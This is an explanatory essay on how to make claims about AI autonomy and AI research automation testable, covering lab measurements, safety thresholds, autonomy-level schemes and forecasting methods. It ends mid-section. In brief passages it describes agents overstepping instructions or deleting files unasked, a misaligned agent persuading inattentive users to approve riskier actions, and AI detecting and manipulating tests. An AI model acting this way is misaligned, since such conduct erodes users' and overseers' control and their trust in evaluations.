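# How to State Claims About AI Autonomy So That Skeptics and Worriers Can Agree on the Evidence

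## What the two sides disagree about, and why evidence has not settled it

An AI system is autonomous to the extent that it can finish a task without a person stepping in to direct or correct it. The argument is mostly about agents, which are AI models connected to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and run in a loop so that they can take many steps toward a goal. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. Skeptics doubt that agents will soon do long, open-ended work without human help, while worriers expect that they will and think such agents could be dangerous. The two camps mostly look at the same results and still disagree.

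A recent example is *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic wanted to measure how much of its own research and development Claude now does. Its staff drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records and messages of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how each kind of task is done, and a separate Claude model graded the work on a scale from 0 (no AI involved) to 5 (AI works entirely alone). According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the work by August, meaning that it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. In February the share was under 1%. None of the work had reached level 5. The exact figure deserves some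 caution because Claude models did both the work and the grading, but the dispute that followed was about what the figure means.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, welcomed the chart but denied that it shows anyone is close to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster. He argued that delegating a task is not yet automating it, and that a company can automate many tasks without automating the whole process or making faster progress. He cites programming as a precedent. A year earlier, people had hoped or feared that software output would explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point, but they still need engineers, they ship only moderately faster, and the gain for users remains unclear. He expects the share of AI-led work to climb toward 100% just as undramatically, with people doing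 the work that falls between tasks and is hard to specify as a task.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, extended the lines on the same chart. The extrapolation gave late 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. The method leaves out any further speedup from the automation itself.

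Both readers accept the number and both expect it to rise. If next year's figure is 60%, neither will have to change his mind.

### Two accounts of what happens next

The two readings go back to texts published in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, describes a scenario, with dates, in which AI companies automate coding, then the rest of AI research, and reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in every domain) during 2027. The scenario depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round faster. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the other camp, puts the start of this loop two to ten years off and argues that it doesn't need a sudden jump, since exponential curves are continuous too.

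The other text is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they say the core of their view is that a long causal chain runs from a more capable model to an effect on society. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn the products, and then organizations and laws have to adapt, which is often the slowest part. Many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so the system cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep improving fast. They reject the label "AI skeptics", which fits them only in that they doubt agents will soon do long, open-ended work without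 people. More recently, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called AI transformative and predicted quick further gains, but pointed to a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

The two groups have trouble agreeing on their crux, the question whose answer would change what they believe about the matter in dispute. The AI 2027 team called self-improvement their key point of disagreement, while noting that it was a sideshow in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor more or less confirm this. They think self-improvement would run into the same outside limits as everything else, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it.

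Adoption data show the same mismatch. A survey found that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor considered the share of hours more informative. The AI Futures Project replied that hours are a poor measure, since an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting.

### What they agree on

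In November 2025, members of both groups published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, organized it and wrote the first draft after a workshop where participants looked for strong near-term disagreements and found none.

Both groups use "strong AGI" to mean something like "humans in the cloud". Such AI systems would learn, adapt, generalize to new situations, work autonomously and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and could do virtually everything people do, faster and cheaper. Until such systems exist, both groups expect AI to behave like a normal technology. They expect that when AI automates one part of AI research, another part will become the bottleneck, so progress will speed up without taking off. Both agree that if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within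 a decade, the result would not be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful.

The two sides disagree about where strong AGI would come from. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a laboratory can produce it by scaling up language models. They think it would take a feedback loop with the real world, which would determine the speed of progress. AI 2027 describes today's systems as forerunners of strong AGI and predicts a sharp acceleration once AI fully automates AI research. At the time of the essay, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, so both sides could agree that it would probably not come before 2029. The worriers have since changed their forecasts, and Lifland and colleagues now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028,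 barring a deliberate slowdown.

The two sides disagree less about policy. Both consider alignment (training AI systems to act in line with human values and expectations) unsolved, and neither would let current systems control critical infrastructure. Both want more transparency and outside auditing of developers, more technical expertise in government, and monitoring for any rapid, secret jump in capabilities.

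Benchmarks are fixed sets of problems for AI systems, with rules for scoring the answers. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems solve nearly all of it, so that it no longer separates them. (The essay sets the bar at matching or beating expert humans.) Both sides expected most existing benchmarks to saturate within a few years, and thought that every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 might be saturated by 2027 or 2028. They draw opposite lessons from this because they disagree about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. On SWE-Bench, for instance, systems try to fix reported problems in real software projects. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that superhuman scores there would not mean that AI can start replacing software engineers, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many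 jobs for at least fifty years. The AI 2027 side grants that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller, and treats two sets of research and software tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated.

Some researchers on neither side share part of the doubt. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warned that capability benchmarks, the main data available, may not reflect automation in the real world. Agreeing on a metric doesn't settle much either. The AI Futures Project long based its forecasts on an agent's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that researchers predict the agent will complete at a stated success rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon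 an agent would need to count as an automated programmer, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added that disagreement over the shape of the trend leads to "vastly different predictions".

A little probability explains why saturation cannot decide the matter. For an undecided reader, a result shifts the odds between two views by the ratio of the probabilities that each view gave it beforehand:

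odds after = odds before × P(result, if the worriers are right) ÷ P(result, if the skeptics are right)

If both sides gave the benchmark an 80% chance of being saturated, the likelihood ratio is 1, so saturation does not help show which side is right, however high the scores are.

### How each side can explain away the other's evidence

A less predictable result might not settle the disagreement either. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held the workshop behind the joint essay over a day and a half in July 2025. People from AI companies, government, academia and civil society discussed AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of improving AI systems. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reported that it will be difficult to use evidence to decide in advance between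 those who expect rapid progress to superintelligence and those who expect a slower climb to a plateau, because each view includes assumptions that explain why progress will return to the expected course even after a contrary observation.

Skeptics and worriers can interpret the same evidence differently. In 2025, AI agents struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A skeptic could take that as a sign of limited general intelligence, while a worrier could reply that the tools around the model were at fault and that performance would catch up quickly once somebody built better ones. AI can also automate a rising share of research tasks. A worrier sees this as the start of a feedback loop, because automating some tasks speeds up the automation of the rest. A skeptic can answer that the automated tasks differ systematically from the others because they are unusually easy to define, describe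 and assess, so progress would stall once only the harder tasks remained.

Both replies are reasonable hypotheses that somebody could test. If the tools explain the failures, then the same model in a better scaffold should stop failing. If the automated tasks are the well-specified ones, agents should do much worse on vague tasks that would take a person just as long. But people seldom state these predictions beforehand, or say when they would give up the explanation. A worrier who is waiting for better tools in 2027 can still be waiting for them in 2029, and a skeptic can move the predicted limit each time agents pass it.

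People do sometimes change their minds. The forecasters behind AI 2027 moved their dates later during 2025, and in November 2026 they moved them sharply earlier. The main cause of the second move was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Even their most aggressive forecast, made less than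 three months before, had put the chance of so large a speedup by November at under 4%, and having that probability in writing let them see how unexpected the result was.

It surprised them in the direction they already leaned, though, and the two sides ended up disagreeing more. On the day Kapoor and colleagues published their new dates, they also announced a research organization founded on the thesis that human and organizational change will set the pace. Outsiders can do little to judge who is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and even the people who saw the redacted material could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

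### Four models of AI research automation

Toner and colleagues attributed much of the misunderstanding at the workshop to participants' different pictures of how automation proceeds, and they described four such pictures.

In the explosion model, AI takes over a growing fraction of the research. The boost to productivity is small at first, perhaps 20%, then grows to 10 times, 100 times and 1,000 times. At that pace, AI soon takes over the tasks that were hard to automate. The fizzle model starts the same way, but each round of research yields too little to drive the next. For example, if each round brings half the gain of the one before, the total gain approaches a limit no matter how many rounds follow.

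The third model takes its name from Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science about speeding up one part of a system. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If AI does 60% of the research six times as fast, the research as a whole goes twice as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI would raise that factor only to 2.5, because people would still do the other 40% at the old speed. In the expanding pie model, the work left to people also changes, because as AI takes over existing tasks, researchers keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do.

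| Model | People's part in the research | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Falls toward zero | Accelerates, and the acceleration compounds |
| Fizzle | Shrinks | Levels off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | Stays large, in the areas AI cannot automate | Manageable; the slowest human work sets the limit |
| Expanding pie | Stays central, but moves to new work | Possibly very fast |

Researchers cannot distinguish an explosion from an expanding pie by measuring only pace, or from a fizzle by measuring only how much of the work people still do. They need to measure both for long enough that the curves separate, and the early observations do not meet that requirement.

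METR's doubling fits all four models, at least if the pace at which AI models improve is a fair proxy for the speed of research. It could be the start of an explosion, the best year of a fizzle, or the 60% case above. Anthropic's experience with code is no more decisive. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that human review of code had become the new bottleneck there. That looks like Amdahl's law, but also like an expanding pie, since checking so much machine-written code is largely a new job. A believer in the explosion model will say that AI will take over the reviewing next. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year. But as Toner and colleagues had anticipated, when nobody has yet seen a bottleneck, it is hard to know whether none exists or one has not yet taken effect.

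### What a claim needs before evidence can decide it

A usable claim names an event that people can observe, but much of the talk about AI "timelines" does not. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things the word can refer to, including the development of a system with particular capabilities, some effect in the physical world, and the death of everyone. The remedy is to operationalize the claim, which means giving a rule that turns it into something people can observe and count. Anthropic's safety policy has such a rule for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI and not to more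 computing power or other inputs.

That threshold is far better than "AI is speeding things up", but people still interpret it differently. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. A claim therefore also needs a judge, preferably one with no stake in the answer, and someone has to decide beforehand what a word like "plausibly" requires.

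A prediction also needs a date, or its author can always say it hasn't come true yet. Because *AI 2027* gave dates and numbers, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) could report that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75% based on preliminary data. They deserve credit for publishing a grade that counted against them, but they were grading their own predictions, and averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% from the start.

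The last requirement is a result that would count against the person making the claim. Narayanan and Kapoor have named one, strong AGI within a decade, but their AI as Normal Technology guide also argues that people may not know whether "AGI" exists even after someone has built it. Their test works only if someone writes down what would count as strong AGI. A claim can also be checkable and still not help settle this dispute. For example, it would be easy to test the prediction that at the end of 2029 agents will still fail at booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. But the joint Asterisk essay says that none of its writers would be much surprised by such failures, so they would not count against either side.

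## Deciding which kind of autonomy the claim is about

People use the word "autonomous" for at least four properties of an agent. Permission is what the developer or owner lets the agent do without asking. Capability is what it can finish without help. Use is what people actually let it do, whatever the settings allow. Propensity is what it tends to do unasked, such as deleting files unrelated to its task. Skeptics who doubt that agents are autonomous normally mean capability. Worriers often also mean propensity. A company that advertises an autonomous product may mean only that customers can switch off the confirmation prompts.

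An agent can rank high on one property and low on another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent whose only tool is a calculator, but which runs continuously in the background and does large volumes of calculations unsupervised. Its permission and use are about as high as they can be, but it has no capability for open-ended work and hardly any means of doing something unasked. One of the best current models, placed in a scaffold that makes it ask before every action, would have great capability and almost no permission.

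The distinction also matters for judging danger. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, on agents that might intentionally cause harm inside AI companies, groups its findings under means, motive and opportunity, which correspond roughly to capability, propensity and permission. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Either argument could fail while the other holds. A log showing that an agent overstepped its instructions supports a worrier's claim about propensity, but a skeptic can accept the log and still doubt that the agent could finish a month's work.

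### Five levels named after the user's role

Feng and colleagues use autonomy in the sense of permission. They define it as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without involving its user, who may be a person or another AI system. They distinguish five levels by what is left for the user to do.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
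| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and may suggest actions | Plans and directs all the work; the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Can edit the plan and the agent's work, and take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice and preferences | Can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
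| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Approves or rejects such actions and supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision itself | Can read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch |

They illustrate the levels with one request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the user does the research and the agent suggests search terms or summarizes a report. At level 2, the user and agent divide the work. If a level 2 agent hits a paywall, it tells the user, who decides whether to get the article or skip it. A level 4 agent asks for the login details it needs and otherwise ignores articles it cannot open. For the final report, a level 3 agent may ask what the user wants it to be like, a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it, and a level 5 agent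 writes the report without asking.

The model, the tools, the computer and the request are the same throughout. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, which a developer can make separately from decisions about capability. This is right within limits. The example shows that one set of capabilities is compatible with every level, but not that the agent would do good work at every level, and they accept that capability influences autonomy. A developer can restrict a strong agent as much as he likes. If he gives a weak one level 5 permissions, it will run without help and probably fail, unless the task is simple and well defined. Feng and colleagues warn that small errors compound when nobody intervenes. They see a case for level 5 mainly where a user's intervention would make the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment.

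A level also describes the design, and people may not behave as the designer intended. Users who approve dozens of actions a day can start to approve them unread, and then a level 4 agent operates close to level 5. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an open problem and suggest that a misaligned agent could exploit it by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. The agent's propensity would then have changed its permissions in practice, even though nobody changed the settings.

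### Certificates, and a test that measures something else

Feng and colleagues propose using the levels to issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The outside body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. It would run its own private tests, then issue the certificate or send the case back. The autonomy case is based on the safety case, in which a developer sets out objectives, arguments and evidence that a system is safe in a given setting.

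Certificates could help an engineer combining agents from several developers. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or audit them. Certificates could also make risk assessment more precise. In many safety frameworks, the question is whether an agent can complete some dangerous task alone, such as earning its own money. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can do it after a user clicks once to approve it is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

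The difficult part to certify is "no higher". A tester can observe that an agent asked for approval in every trial, but the certificate is a promise about situations outside the trials, where the agent's behavior depends on its propensity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. Certificates would also expire quickly. A new tool, or a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, can change when an agent consults its user, so the developer would have to renew the certificate, although minor updates might go through faster.

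Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation to find an agent's level. The tester sets a success threshold and first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user involved. An agent that reaches the threshold counts as level 5. If it falls short, a user stands by to approve or reject actions in the next round, gives advice in the round after that, and becomes more involved each round until the agent succeeds. The tester then determines the level from logs of what the user did. It can take five rounds to place an agent at level 1, so a tester may prefer to start at the level she expects and move up or down.

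The result depends on the threshold. Suppose an agent completes 70% of the tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with advice. It is at level 5 if the threshold is 70%, level 4 if it is 80% and level 3 if it is 90%. More importantly, the procedure measures the least help an agent needs to succeed on those tasks, which is a matter of capability, but the levels describe how much help its developer designed it to request, which is a matter of permission. A strong agent designed to consult its user often is at level 3, but this test could put it at level 5 if it continues working when nobody answers.

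For the dispute between skeptics and worriers, the assisted evaluation is more useful than the levels because it could show whether an agent that fails alone needs one approval or constant direction. It keeps the tasks fixed and varies the help, whereas researchers who measure time horizons allow no help and vary the length of the task.

### Levels for cars, for AGI and for several things at once

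The best-known levels of autonomy are those for cars. SAE J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, has six levels, from 0 to 5, which apply to a driving feature rather than the whole car. At level 1, the feature either steers or controls the speed. At level 2, it does both while the driver supervises. At level 3, it does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must take over on request. At level 4, it no longer needs anyone to take over under those conditions, and at level 5, it isn't limited to particular conditions. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. A slow shuttle that drives itself around one campus can therefore be at level 4, while a system that handles most motorways as a driver supervises stays at level 2, even though the shuttle's job is easier in most respects.

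*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, has separate scales for performance and autonomy. They rate performance by comparing an AI system with skilled adults, and consider narrow and general systems separately. Their autonomy scale has six levels: no AI (level 0), then AI as a tool (1), consultant (2), collaborator (3), expert (4) and agent (5). They argue that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but that a lower level may still be the better choice. There is no official assessor, so whoever applies the scale assigns the level. The level names can cause confusion, because the consultant in *Levels of AGI* is the AI, whereas for Feng and colleagues it is the user, at level 3.

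In 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed describing an agent with a profile instead of a single ladder. The profile covers four properties: the agent's autonomy, its efficacy (how far it can affect its environment), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and its generality (the range of tasks it can handle). The analyst who draws up the profile scores each property. A profile separates properties that a ladder combines, but readers can't tell from it which of two agents is "more autonomous" overall unless someone decides how much generality is worth a given amount of efficacy.

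### When AI research itself crosses a threshold

AI companies use another kind of level in their safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would call for stronger precautions. The thresholds for AI research matter most to this dispute. Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, 2026 and still listed version 3.4, in effect since July 8, as current.

Under that version, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if it meets the condition Cotra summarized, an observed or expected AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress. The full wording of the second condition is stricter than her summary. It also requires that the pace be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, that the earlier record used for comparison span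 at least three generations of models, and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic defines doubling as two years' worth of progress in one. If computing power and algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, since twice the input need not give twice the progress. Anthropic also doesn't count AI offsetting a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its normal rate without AI, and AI brings it back to normal, Anthropic has not crossed the threshold even though AI has doubled the pace.

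Anthropic took several attempts to reach this wording. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, clarified in April that doubling referred to progress and not productivity, and excluded the offsetting case in July. The company describes most of the April changes as clarifications, and admits in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, anyone who bet on the February wording would have seen the terms change twice in five months.

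The evidence has caused as much difficulty as the wording. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". The tests had saturated, and the determination rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

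By the summer, the argument had narrowed to a small numerical difference. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not. The wide range of METR's later estimates shows that no available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

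Whether the threshold has been met depends on what is being judged, as two Anthropic documents from November 2026 show. On November 9, the company published the system card (the technical report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5.2. The card concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. A day later, the company told investors in a filing that it had now met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner points out, both can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. A worrier can therefore quote the filing accurately, and a skeptic the card. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, because the filing doesn't name the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them or when.

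People also disagree about the model itself. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought, with some uncertainty, that it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, which bears on the first way of crossing the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected on the second. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he cited METR's finding that research at Anthropic was already going almost twice as fast, and described such determinations as ultimately a matter of "vibes".

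Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They report it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission. Once Anthropic considers the threshold crossed, it must get an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions. The reviewers can publish their disagreement but cannot overrule the company.

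OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. An internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was revising the framework, so these definitions may not last. OpenAI also applies the label "Critical" to categories other than AI research. According to its *Path to Astra*, it gave its model Astra that designation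 in September for its ability to find and exploit security flaws.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also separates acceleration from automation. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at a roughly comparable total cost. Google's own governance bodies assess whether a model has reached either level. Because all three companies revise their definitions, anyone predicting whether a model will cross a threshold has to name the company, the version and the date, and say whether the company's own announcement settles the prediction.

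### One coding agent under every scheme

Suppose a programmer gives a coding agent a list of bugs in the evening. The agent works overnight in its own copy of the project, writing and testing code. In the morning, it asks her to approve the changes before it merges them into the main version.

| Scheme | What someone classifies | Who assigns the level | The overnight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five user roles | How far the design leaves the user out | Developer, or an outside body issuing certificates | Level 4: the user is an approver |
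| Assisted evaluation | Least help needed for a set success rate | Tester | Unknown until someone runs the test |
| SAE J3016 | Who does the driving and who must take over | Manufacturer | Applies only to vehicles; the nearest match is level 4 |
| *Levels of AGI*, autonomy scale | The AI's role beside a person | Whoever applies the scale | Probably level 4: AI as an expert |
| Four-part profile | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality | Analyst | High autonomy; effects limited to software; the rest depends on its tasks |
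| Company thresholds for AI research | Replacement of research staff, or a faster pace of progress | The company | No level, since one agent's working hours show neither |

Small changes in how the agent is set up can change its level on the scale of user roles. If it has to discuss its plan with the programmer before starting, it drops to level 3. If she sets it to merge automatically once its tests pass, it rises to level 5, even though its capabilities haven't changed. The match with SAE J3016 is loose because a car journey can't be reviewed and rejected afterwards, as the agent's work can.

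Now suppose that she replaces the model with a much weaker one and changes nothing else. The code gets worse, but the agent still works all night and asks before merging, so its level on the scale of user roles is still 4. Of the schemes in the table, only the assisted evaluation would be sure to show the change in how much help the agent needs. A high level is therefore not evidence of high capability. A developer may grant wide permissions because an agent is very good, but also because its task is easy, because mistakes would do little harm, or because the developer is careless. Nor is a low level evidence of weakness, since a prudent company might put its most capable agent under the tightest control.

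Levels can still settle some arguments. If one person says a product acts alone and another says it needs approval, they can look up its permissions. After an accident, the same information helps establish who was supposed to be watching. But skeptics and worriers disagree about capability, so they have to specify in advance how much help the agent gets, which tasks it must complete, and at what success rate. For example, they could replace "Agents will be fully autonomous by 2028" with "By the end of 2027, an agent whose user may only approve or reject its actions will complete 80% of this list of month-long projects." The two sides can then assign different probabilities to the same claim.

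## Finding questions whose answers would change both sides' minds

When two people give different probabilities to the same claim, they can later see whose forecast was closer. The result helps with their larger disagreement only if it also changes at least one person's position, and questions that do this are hard to find. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events, ran the most thorough search so far. It was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to establish what evidence would change their minds.

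### Eight weeks with the other side

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The 11 skeptics were two domain experts and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the search for this group began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The skeptics doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, but not necessarily that agents would do long, open-ended work.

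The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the study and the median concerned participant 31. They read background material, argued on a forum, and met an opponent by video every two weeks. In these meetings, each had to summarize the other's view before they looked for cruxes together. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments much as that group did, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. Yet the skeptics' median forecast of catastrophe moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Little of this change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI in the preceding months. A peer-reviewed version of the study appeared as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

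Scientists who try this kind of collaboration do somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of participants reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers that amounted to "it's complicated". But some of them had joint studies that showed when each side's theory held. The participants in the AI project had no such results, because they were arguing about future events.

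The participants could still say in advance which events would change their minds. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline around 2030. Each participant spent ten minutes on most of the questions and about an hour on each of four others. Participants estimated how likely a "yes" was, and how likely catastrophe would be after a "yes". The researchers then calculated what each participant's forecast of catastrophe must be after a "no".

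### What an answer is worth to one person

Rosenberg and colleagues rated the questions by their value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to improve her forecast of the ultimate question. Call the ultimate event U (here, catastrophe by 2100) and the event in the candidate question C. Then

value of information = P(C) × D[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U if not C), P(U)]

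D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

D[*p*, *q*] = *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*))

It is the improvement in score that a forecaster can expect from switching from *q* to *p*, if *p* is right and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. The logarithm makes a move from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would in percentage points, which matters when half the participants are near zero. The most valuable question possible would reveal U itself. Its value is the entropy of the current forecast, a standard measure of uncertainty:

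maximum = −P(U) × log P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × log(1 − P(U))

Take a concerned participant who puts catastrophe at 25%. She finds a question with a 20% chance of a "yes". After a "yes" her forecast would be 6.2%, and after a "no" 29.7%. The average of the two outcomes has to return her present forecast, and it does:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

If the average had come out lower, she would already expect to become less worried, so she should lower her forecast now. With logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0536 for a "yes" and 0.0025 for a "no". The value of information is therefore 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. The maximum for a forecast of 25% is 0.244, so the answer removes about 5.2% of her uncertainty on average. A "yes" would cut her estimate of the risk by three-quarters, but she expects a "no", which would barely change it.

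A skeptic at 1% might also find a question with a 20% chance of a "yes", which would move him to 3.37%, while a "no" would move him to 0.41%. The weighted average is 0.674% + 0.328%, or 1% apart from rounding. The value of information is about 0.0023 out of a possible 0.0243, or 9.5%. He learns much less than she does in absolute terms, but the most he could learn is also lower.

Rosenberg and colleagues constructed both examples to illustrate a result. They measured the value of each participant's single best question as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of knowing the outcome for certain. The median was 5.29% in the concerned group and 9.53% in the skeptical group, and the two calculations closely match these figures.

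A skeptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever rise to 1% or more, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Whatever the question, such a skeptic cannot consistently expect to change their mind much.

### The METR question, and why it narrowed the gap so little

An answer can be valuable to one person and still leave her further from her opponent. The second measure, value of discrimination, shows how much closer two people should expect to be once they know the answer:

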